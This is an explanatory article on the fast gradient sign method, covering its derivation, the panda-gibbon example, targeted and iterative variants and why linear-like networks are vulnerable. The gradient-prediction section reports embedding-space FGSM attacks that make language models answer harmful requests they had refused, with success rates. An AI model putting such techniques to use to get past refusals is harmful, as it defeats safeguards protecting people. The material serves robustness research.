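# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and Untargeted Misclassification of ImageNet Classifiers

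## ImageNet classifiers and untargeted attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and demonstrated it on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The altered image, called an adversarial example, usually looks unchanged to a person.

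### From pixels to a ranked list

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and in an ordinary 8-bit file each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. One unit on this scale is called a grey level. Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Software often rescales the values before they enter the network, for example to between 0 and 1, so papers give the size of a change in different units. A change of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale is about 2.5 grey levels.

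The classifier is a neural network, a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The last layer produces a score (or logit) for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

Scores can be negative and have no fixed range. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

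pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose there were only three classes and a photograph of a husky produced scores of 5, 3 and 1.

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Loss if this is the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 5 | 148.4 | 0.867 | 0.143 |
| Eskimo dog | 3 | 20.1 | 0.117 | 2.143 |
| Container ship | 1 | 2.7 | 0.016 | 4.143 |

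The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change them, and a difference of 2 always makes the higher-scoring class about 7.4 times as probable as the other.

Sorting the classes by score gives the ranked list. The top class for the unaltered image is the original class, and the second is the runner-up class. The original class's margin over another class is its score minus that class's score, so the husky has a margin of 2 over the Eskimo dog and 4 over the ship. The prediction changes when a margin falls below zero. For example, if the scores were 3.9 for the husky, 4.1 for the Eskimo dog and 1 for the ship, the Eskimo dog would win with a probability of 0.54, against 0.44 for the husky.

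The original class, which the classifier predicts before the attack, may differ from the true class, which is the label in the dataset. For example, a classifier may wrongly rank "Eskimo dog" first for an unaltered photograph labelled "Siberian husky".

### Loss and the input gradient

Training needs a single number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write it as J(X, y) = −log p(y|X), the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class y for the image X. The last column of the table shows the loss for each possible true class. The loss is 0.143 if the true class is "husky", but the same scores would give a loss of 4.143 if it were "container ship".

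The loss formula contains only the probability of the true class. Raising the loss therefore lowers that probability, but does not determine which other classes become more probable.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight shows which way to adjust it, and backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing these derivatives. It starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to each class's score, which is the probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the true class. For the husky photograph, this gives −0.133 for the husky and 0.117 and 0.016 for the other two classes, so a small rise in the husky's score lowers the loss, and a small rise in either of the other scores increases it.

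Backpropagation works from the scores back to the image one layer at a time, using the chain rule. At each layer, it computes derivatives for the layer's weights, which are used in training, and for the layer's input, which are used to compute the derivatives for the preceding layer. The first layer's input is the image, so the calculation ends with a derivative for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Together, these derivatives form the input gradient.

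An attacker keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes the photograph, so the attack uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which ordinary training doesn't need. If the derivative for one blue value is 0.002 per grey level, brightening that value by one level raises the loss by about 0.002. FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative and takes one step, changing each value in the direction that increases the loss.

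Researchers had already used gradients with respect to pixels to see what a network responds to. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 paper on saliency maps, took the derivative of a class's score instead of the loss. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters to the class. A deep network is far from linear, so the paper used the derivative at the particular image as a local substitute for the weights. Large derivatives mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most, and according to the paper, these can be expected to lie on the object. For attacks too, the gradient describes the network exactly at the unaltered image, and less reliably the further the image moves from it.

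### The ImageNet label set

The full ImageNet dataset holds about 14 million images, labelled with nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Researchers usually use "ImageNet classifier" to mean a classifier for a subset of 1,000 classes, which was used in an annual competition from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected candidate pictures from image search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the intended class. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 100,000 test images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. Attack experiments mostly use the validation images.

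No class in the subset is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so "dog" and "husky" cannot both appear, but a great many classes are siblings. For the 2012 competition, the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) count 130 canine classes, including wild relatives such as foxes and wolves, as well as 59 classes of bird, 20 of primate, 17 of snake and 13 of cat. In all, 410 of the 1,000 classes are living things.

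*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorts similar classes into groups and divides the dogs into several, including 31 toy dogs, 26 terriers and 6 huskies. The groups overlap, so the Boston bull appears both with the toy dogs and in a group with the pug, the boxer and the bulldog. Norfolk terrier and Norwich terrier are separate classes, so confusing them counts as an error just as much as mistaking a terrier for a ship.

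Some of the labels are also wrong or incomplete. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors. But Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the whole validation set with trained annotators and revised class definitions, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. A few pairs of classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", are equivalent.

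An untargeted attack can count as successful under the original labels even when the new prediction is also correct. For example, an attack might change the prediction from "keyboard" to "mouse" on an image that shows both.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier ranks the true class first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks the true class in the top five. Many papers, including *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), report the corresponding errors instead. Top-5 error, for example, is the share of images whose true class is not among the top five predictions.

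The competition allowed five guesses because each image had only one label. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. An algorithm cannot determine which of the two was labelled, so the organisers did not penalise it for listing both.

The organisers also tried a third measure, which penalised a mistake more heavily the further apart the two classes were in the hierarchy. Confusing two breeds of dog was penalised less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the competitors in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error. That was reasonable for comparing classifiers, but it is a drawback for studying attacks, because neither top-1 nor top-5 error reflects how bad a mistake is. An attack that only swaps the first and second classes ruins top-1 accuracy but leaves top-5 accuracy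 unchanged.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error on the benchmark fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the winner was AlexNet, a deep convolutional network. GoogLeNet lowered it to 6.7% in 2014, and ResNet to 3.57% in 2015, below the roughly 5% error of a trained human. By 2017 it was 2.25%. EVA-02, the best model that Volkov and colleagues tested, has a top-1 accuracy of 91.3% against the original labels, excluding images with no valid class. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scores 72.5%.

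### How large a change, and what kind of attack

Researchers limit the size of the change so that the picture stays recognisable. FGSM uses the max norm (L∞), which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The more familiar Euclidean length (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Moving each of 150,528 pixel values by 2 grey levels gives a max norm of 2 and a Euclidean length of about 776, while moving a single value by 200 levels gives 200 on both measures. The first change is a hundred times smaller than the second by the max norm but nearly four times larger by Euclidean length.

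Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the precision of image files. An 8-bit file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range, so they argued that a sensible classifier should give the same answer if every pixel changes by less than that. The limit on the max norm is written ε (epsilon), and it is also the step size in FGSM. Many experiments set ε well above one grey level, where file precision no longer justifies the limit and the justification depends on whether a person would notice or mind the change.

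The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes FGSM as an evasion attack, meaning one that alters the input to a trained model. An untargeted evasion attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the model predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, whereas a targeted one must produce a class the attacker has chosen.

Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that untargeted methods can produce "uninteresting misclassifications" on ImageNet, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also built a method that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so that the network classifies a dog as something like an airplane.

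Experimenters also have to decide what to do with images that the classifier gets wrong before the attack. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the 19,025 validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. Kurakin and colleagues kept all 50,000 and compared accuracy before and after the attack. Percentages from the two kinds of experiment are not directly comparable.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, such as FGSM, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's output, which may include scores or only the top label. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture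 but not its weights.

A white-box method can work without access to the attacked model's weights if the attacker computes the alteration on a different model and relies on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool others. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated this by printing altered versions of a photograph of a washing machine and viewing them through a recognition app on a phone. The app mislabelled them, although the researchers had not used its model to make the images.

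### The discovery in 2013

Deliberate evasion of classifiers is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to 2004 work on spam filters and to theoretical work from 1988. In 2013, a group led by Battista Biggio and another that included Szegedy and Zaremba independently used gradients to systematically find inputs that evade classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep image classifiers were vulnerable and gave adversarial examples their name.

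Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a label of their choice, so their attack was targeted. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) sets out the problem as follows. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the image x′ closest to x in Euclidean distance that the network classifies as l, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. This is very hard to solve directly, so they minimised a combined quantity:

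c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l)

The first term keeps the new image close to the old one, and the second is small when the network assigns the label l. The constant c sets the balance between them. Since no one knows the right value of c in advance, the procedure tries several and keeps the one that gives the smallest successful change. For each value, an optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS adjusts the image over many steps, computing a new gradient at each one.

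Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs so that AlexNet classified every one as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels. Random noise was far less effective, even when it was much stronger. Networks with other architectures, and networks trained on different data, also misclassified the altered images, which suggests that the effect was not specific to one set of weights.

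L-BFGS required a lot of computation. If the outer search tries ten values of c and each takes 50 gradient computations, a single image needs 500. That is tolerable for a demonstration on 64 photographs. But Szegedy and colleagues had also found that training a network on adversarial examples could improve it, which requires generating new examples repeatedly as the weights change. With more than a million training images, L-BFGS was too slow to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this as the reason such training had not been practical, and proposed a method that needs one gradient computation per image.

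## How the fast gradient sign method computes its perturbation

The method that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed fits in one line:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

- x is the clean image, as the grid of numbers that the network receives, and x_adv is the altered image.
- y is a class label, normally the true class.
- θ (theta) stands for the network's weights, which stay fixed.
- J is the loss, normally the cross-entropy loss.
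- ∇ₓ J is the input gradient, which holds one derivative for each pixel value.
- sign replaces each derivative with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is exactly zero.
- ε is the step size.

The part after the plus sign is the perturbation, written η (eta). The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so a pixel value with a derivative of 0.0003 changes by the same amount as one with a derivative of 0.3. This follows from limiting the change by the max norm.

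### Deriving the formula

Ideally, the attacker would find the η that raises the loss J(x + η) the most, with no entry of η larger than ε. For a deep network, no formula gives that answer. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the clean image:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g · η = J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢηᵢ

Here g is the input gradient, and the sum runs over all pixel values. J(x) does not depend on η, so only the sum matters. Each entry of η appears in one term of the sum, and the limit applies to each entry separately, so the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the term gᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is largest when ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term adds ε|gᵢ|, so the best perturbation is ε · sign(g), and the predicted gain in loss is:

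g · η = ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, derives the same result from Hölder's inequality, which implies that g · η is at most ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| when no entry of η exceeds ε in magnitude. The sign step attains this maximum.

Suppose an image had only four pixel values and ε were 2 grey levels.

| Value before | Derivative per grey level | Change | Predicted gain in loss | Value after |
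|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | +2 | 0.60 | 102 |
| 40 | −0.05 | −2 | 0.10 | 38 |
| 251 | 0.10 | +2 | 0.20 | 253 |
| 180 | −0.15 | −2 | 0.30 | 178 |

The absolute derivatives add up to 0.60, so the predicted gain is 2 × 0.60 = 1.20. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, a rise of 1.20 divides the true class's probability by about 3.3. A probability of 0.87 would fall to 0.26. The second value contributes only 0.10 of the gain, but the attacker gains nothing by leaving it unchanged, because the max norm limits each value separately. A real image has 150,528 such terms, so even very small derivatives can add up to a large gain.

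For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation within the limit. The loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the sign step shifts this sum as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. On pixel values from 0 to 1, one step with ε = 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the derivatives change as the image changes, so the step is optimal only for the linear approximation, and the actual increase in loss can be smaller or larger than predicted.

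### A Euclidean limit gives a different step

If the attacker limits the Euclidean length of η instead, the pixel values have to share a common budget. Spending more on one value leaves less for the others, so the sizes of the derivatives now matter. Among all perturbations of length ε, the one with the largest g · η points along the gradient itself:

η = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

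In the four-pixel example, the sign step (+2, −2, +2, −2) has a Euclidean length of 4 and a predicted gain of 1.20, the largest possible under the max-norm limit of 2. A step of the same length along the gradient, about (+3.4, −0.6, +1.1, −1.7), has a predicted gain of 1.41, the largest possible for that Euclidean length. But it moves the first value by 3.4 grey levels, which breaks the max-norm limit. Shrinking the whole step until the first value moves by only 2 reduces the predicted gain to 0.83.

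*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives the general rule that, to a first approximation, the largest possible gain is ε times the "dual norm" of the gradient. For a max-norm limit, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute derivatives. For a Euclidean limit, it is the gradient's Euclidean length. If the attacker limits the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute derivative, and the best step changes only the corresponding input value. The *attacks module* of CleverHans, a software library for testing classifiers, offers all three limits under the name "fast gradient method" and reserves "fast gradient sign method" for the max norm.

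The dual norm also gives a way to compare images. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) uses it to argue that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable to gradient attacks. FGSM always moves the pixels by ε, but the attacker can expect to increase the loss more when the gradient is larger.

Some researchers have criticised the sign function for discarding the sizes of the derivatives. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision systems, describes several replacements. One is the fast gradient non-sign method, whose inventors used a Taylor expansion to argue that the sign step points in an inefficient direction. Other researchers scaled the gradient directly and reported better transfer to other models. These findings are consistent with the derivation, because under a max-norm limit no other step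 has a larger predicted gain on the attacked model. However, the sign step uses more Euclidean length than it needs, as the four-pixel example shows, and the derivation does not cover transfer to models whose gradients the attacker never computed.

### The algorithm in order

*Adversarial example using FGSM*, a tutorial for the machine learning library TensorFlow, runs the whole procedure on a photograph of a Labrador retriever. It attacks MobileNetV2, a small ImageNet classifier.

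1. **Preparation.** The code resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales its values to run from −1 to 1.
2. **Forward pass.** The network turns the prepared image into probabilities for the 1,000 classes.
3. **Loss.** The code computes the cross-entropy loss for the label "Labrador retriever".
4. **Backward pass.** Backpropagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 150,528 values.
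5. **Sign.** The code replaces each derivative with its sign.
6. **Addition.** It multiplies the signs by ε and adds them to the prepared image.
7. **Clipping.** It sets any value above 1 to 1, and any value below −1 to −1.

The tutorial then runs the altered image through the network to see whether the prediction has changed, which is not tested in any of the seven steps. In their paper on adversarial examples in the physical world, Kurakin and colleagues noted that neither FGSM nor the iterative methods they compared it with guarantee a misclassification.

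Ordinary classification needs only the first two steps. The attack adds five more, of which the backward pass takes the most computation, and runs that pass once per image. The step size first appears in the sixth step, so an attacker can compute the signs once and reuse them with different step sizes, as the tutorial does with 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15.

Clipping can reduce the change made to very bright and very dark pixels. If the third value in the four-pixel example had started at 254, adding 2 would have given 256, which an 8-bit file cannot hold. Clipping would limit it to 255, and the predicted gain from that value would be 0.10 instead of 0.20. A value that starts at 255 with a positive derivative cannot change. The real gain on an overexposed photograph can therefore be less than ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| even where the linear approximation is accurate.

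CleverHans clips pixel values only if the user supplies lower and upper bounds. Without clipping, the network can receive values that no photograph contains. CleverHans also has an option to ignore derivatives at pixels that are already at a bound and would be pushed past it. Under a max-norm limit, this option doesn't change the clipped image, because the other pixels already move by the full ε. Under a Euclidean limit, it lets the other pixels change more.

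### The true label or the predicted one

The original formula uses the true class as y, so the attacker needs to know it. The attacker can instead use the class the model ranks first on the clean image. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends this for measuring robustness, to avoid "label leaking", in which a model trained on FGSM images learns to recognise the true label from the perturbation. CleverHans uses the model's prediction by default for the same reason.

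FGSM computes the same perturbation from the true label as from the predicted label if the classifier is right about the clean image, but the perturbations differ if it is wrong. Suppose a classifier ranks "Eskimo dog" first for a photograph labelled "Siberian husky". With the true label, FGSM pushes down the probability of "Siberian husky", which was not ranked first, so the prediction may well remain "Eskimo dog". With the predicted label, FGSM pushes down the probability of "Eskimo dog", and the prediction may change to "Siberian husky", which is correct.

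In an experiment on all 50,000 validation images, an attack that uses the predicted label can correct some of the classifier's mistakes. The drop in accuracy then understates how many correct predictions the attack made wrong. Experiments that keep only correctly classified images avoid this problem.

### The units of the step size

Many networks take rescaled inputs, and ε must be on the same scale as the values the attacker adds it to. If the software computes each input value as (pixel − m) / s, with m and s in grey levels, then a step of ε grey levels becomes ε / s in the network's units. The shift m does not affect the size of a change. The table shows how much the result depends on the scale. Its last row assumes a standard deviation of 0.225, a typical figure for ImageNet photographs on the 0-to-1 scale.

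| Input scale | One grey level on that scale | ε = 0.01 in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 2.55 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 1.28 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by 0.225 | 0.0174 | 0.57 |

Rescaling by a positive factor changes the size of each derivative but not its sign, so FGSM moves every pixel value in the same direction on all four scales. The step size ε and the clipping bounds still need converting. Some software divides the red, green and blue values by slightly different factors, in which case an equal step in grey levels needs a slightly different ε for each colour.

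Software tools also follow different conventions. The TensorFlow tutorial applies ε directly to inputs that run from −1 to 1, so its smallest step of 0.01 is about 1.3 grey levels. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.gradient_method* first multiplies the perturbation by the width of the valid range, if the user has set one, so the same ε would give a step twice as large on the same inputs. CleverHans has a default step size of 0.3. For inputs from 0 to 1, that is about 77 grey levels, which would visibly damage a photograph. For inputs from 0 to 255, it is only 0.3 of a grey level, which rounding to whole levels would erase.

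Papers report the step size, ε, on different scales. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.25 on MNIST, which is about 64 grey levels. They justified it by noting that MNIST images are almost purely black and white and that people can still read the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used a step of 0.1 on data preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues always give ε on the 0-to-255 scale, which makes their ImageNet results easier to compare.

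### The panda and the gibbon

In the best-known FGSM example, Goodfellow and colleagues used GoogLeNet's gradient to apply one step to a photograph of a panda. They printed the network's top class and its probability under each picture.

| Picture | Top class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | Panda | 57.7% |
| Sign pattern alone | Nematode | 8.2% |
| Photograph plus 0.007 × sign pattern | Gibbon | 99.3% |

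The pattern looks like coloured noise to a person. GoogLeNet classified it as a nematode, a kind of roundworm, with very low confidence, and predicted "gibbon" only when given the photograph with the pattern added. The pattern therefore does not work by adding a faint picture of a gibbon that the network would recognise by itself.

The panda's probability fell from 57.7% to at most 0.7%, so the loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96. The panda's score was at least 0.3 above the gibbon's on the clean photograph and at least 4.9 below it afterwards, so one step changed the difference between the two scores by more than 5.

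According to the caption, the step size of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers, which is one grey level on that network's input scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be about 1.8 grey levels, so the caption implies that GoogLeNet's input range is a little less than 2 units wide.

Goodfellow gave a slightly different account in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, saying that the researchers altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network by too little to change the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) likewise describes the perturbation as too small to save in a standard 8-bit PNG file. A change of one full grey level would alter such a file, so these accounts do not quite match the caption. If they are right, the demonstration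 required direct access to the network's input, because saving the altered panda as an ordinary picture would have removed the perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues report only the top class for each picture, not how the remaining 42.3% of the clean photograph's probability was divided among the other classes. The gibbon may therefore have been the runner-up on the clean photograph or ranked much lower. The panda is also a single picture, chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often the method works.

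### Choosing the wrong class

The formula needs only two changes to aim at a particular class. The attacker computes the loss as if the chosen class were the right answer, then subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y_target))

Adding the sign of the gradient to the image raises the loss for the true class. A targeted version of the method computes the gradient of the loss for a chosen target class and subtracts its sign, which lowers that loss and makes the target more probable. Kurakin and colleagues call this the one-step target class method. As the target, they used either a random class or the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the clean image.

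If the target for the husky photograph with scores of 5, 3 and 1 is "container ship", the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores are 0.867 for the husky, 0.117 for the Eskimo dog and −0.984 for the ship. Subtracting the gradient therefore mainly pushes the ship's score up and the husky's down. In the untargeted attack, the derivative for the ship was only 0.016, so its score hardly affected the direction of the step.

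A single step can still fail to produce the target class, since changing the pixels to raise one class's score may raise another's more. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this concern after a related experiment on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. They started from random noise and added a multiple of the gradient of the chosen class's probability, without taking its sign. One step produced the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but 24.7% for airplanes. They expected the method to do worse on datasets with more classes, because there are more ways to raise the wrong score by accident.

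### Taking several smaller steps

The gradient is exact only at the clean image, and FGSM relies on it for the full distance ε. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method, which takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₙ, y)))

Here α is the size of each small step. The Clip function keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255 and within ε of its value in the clean image. FGSM always satisfies the second condition, but without clipping, many small steps could change a pixel value by more than ε.

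Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 grey level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. This is enough for a pixel value to reach the edge of the permitted range, with a few steps to spare for values that change direction on the way. They chose the number by rule of thumb to keep the amount of computation manageable. At ε = 16, the attack needs 20 gradient computations per image instead of one.

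Subtracting the sign for the least likely class at every step combines the two changes and gives Kurakin and colleagues' iterative least-likely class method. Both iterative methods can follow the curvature of the loss, for example by moving a pixel value up for several steps and then back down, whereas FGSM fixes the direction of each value's change at the start.

### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

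FGSM is already fast, but the backward pass still takes up much of its running time on large models. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, May 2026) removes the backward pass. The method runs the model forward only to an intermediate layer and takes its output, the hidden state h. It then estimates the gradient with a linear formula, Ah + b, and takes the usual step along the sign of the estimate.

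Ciosek and colleagues fitted the matrix A and the vector b in a training stage. They ran ordinary forward and backward passes on a set of examples, recorded each hidden state with the true gradient, and used ridge regression, a standard method for fitting linear models. They proved that a linear formula gives the best possible estimate in an idealised model of very wide networks, but for real networks the estimate is only approximate.

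FGSM can tolerate some error in the estimate because it uses only the signs. In the four-pixel example, a wrong sign for the second derivative would reduce the predicted gain from 1.20 to 1.00, while a wrong sign for the first would reduce it to zero. The estimate therefore has to be right mainly where the derivatives are large.

Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on language models, not image classifiers. They altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words of a prompt inside the model, and counted an attack as successful if the model gave a harmful answer to a request it had previously refused. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection for such tests. On Qwen3-4B, ordinary FGSM succeeded on 12.6% of the requests and the predicted gradient on 6.8%. But the predicted gradient produced 60.5 perturbations per second instead of 5.1, so successful attacks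 per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate fell less, from 18.6% to 15.4%, and successful attacks per second rose from 1.37 to 7.28.

The results were less favourable on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, where the success rate of FGSM against Qwen2.5-3B fell from 22% to 4%. The method also gained little from repeated steps. Ten steps with exact gradients succeeded on 35.6% of the HarmBench requests for Qwen3-4B, but ten steps with predicted gradients succeeded on only 3.9%, perhaps because the errors build up.

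An attacker must also train a new predictor for each model and type of attack. For a Euclidean version of the attack on Qwen2.5-3B, training took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the attacker had to process between 1,280 and 2,113 examples before the method saved any time overall. An attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would exceed that number, but this work does not test how accurately a linear formula can predict the input gradient of an ImageNet classifier.

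## Why many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output

In the panda example, a change of about one grey level per pixel value moved the difference between two scores by more than 5. Szegedy and colleagues, who found similar sensitivity in 2013, suggested that misclassified images lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. They thought the strong non-linearity of deep networks made such pockets possible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions of their many inputs.

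### Adding up 150,528 small effects

The simplest classifier gives each class a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. If a perturbation η changes the image, the score becomes:

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

The sign step that raises this score is η = ε · sign(w). It makes every term of w · η positive, so the score rises by ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the rise is εmn, which grows with n even though the step size ε stays the same.

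A 224 by 224 colour image has n = 150,528 pixel values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the change to each pixel value adds 0.00007 to the score, and together the changes add about 10.5. A rise of 10.5 in one class's score relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by more than 36,000.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel value moves up or down by ε. The average effect on the score is zero, and its standard deviation is:

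ε √(Σᵢ wᵢ²) = 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.027

The aligned step therefore moves the score √n, or about 388, times as far as typical noise does. If 0.007 is one grey level, as in the panda example, noise would need steps of 388 grey levels to have the same typical effect, which is more than the whole range of an 8-bit image. The ratio is somewhat smaller if the weights differ in size, and is about 310 if they follow a bell curve.

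Goodfellow and colleagues described the effect as a kind of "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary picture. A linear model responds to the pattern that best matches its weights, even if other patterns in the image are much stronger.

The parts of a deep network are nearly linear, although the whole network is not a single weighted sum. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Older sigmoid units have an S-shaped response, but designers tune them to stay mostly in its straighter middle part. Designers favor this near-linear behavior because it makes networks easier to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that it also makes them easy to attack.

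### Error rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this explanation by applying one gradient sign step to several kinds of model. Confidence here means the average probability a model gave to its wrong answers.

| Model | Images | ε | Error after the step | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | Not given |
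| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Logistic regression is the clearest case because the sign step is exact for it, so the adding up of small terms is enough to explain the rise in error from 1.6% to 99%. Softmax regression extends this model to ten classes, with one weighted sum for each. It also has no hidden layers, so non-linearity in hidden layers cannot explain its failure either.

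The units in an RBF (radial basis function) network, by contrast, respond to how close an image is to a stored point, not to a weighted sum. The attack still caused many errors, but the network's confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to 1.2% on the attacked images it misclassified. This is only weak evidence for the linear explanation, because shallow RBF networks classify poorly even without an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to train deeper models that were non-linear enough to resist the attack, but these models had high error even on their training images.

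The MNIST steps were also large enough to see easily, at 64 grey levels. These results therefore show that linear models can fail under a sign step, but not whether they fail when the step is invisible.

The researchers moved one image of a 4 by different amounts in the sign direction, both forwards and backwards, and plotted a maxout network's ten scores against ε. Each score followed a few nearly straight segments, and the wrong predictions stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. This is evidence against adversarial examples lying in tiny pockets, because the prediction should then have changed back and forth. However, the plot shows only one image and one network.

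Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also ruled out the idea that the failures come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging would remove. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The averaged model misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed against the whole group and 87.9% of those designed against a single member.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether linearity could explain why different networks often give an altered image the same wrong label. They suspected that the networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. They altered images to fool a deep maxout network, then classified them with the softmax and RBF models. When the maxout network and the model compared with it both misclassified an image, softmax regression chose the maxout network's wrong class 84.6%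 of the time, against 54.3% for the RBF network. They acknowledged that linearity does not account for all the shared mistakes.

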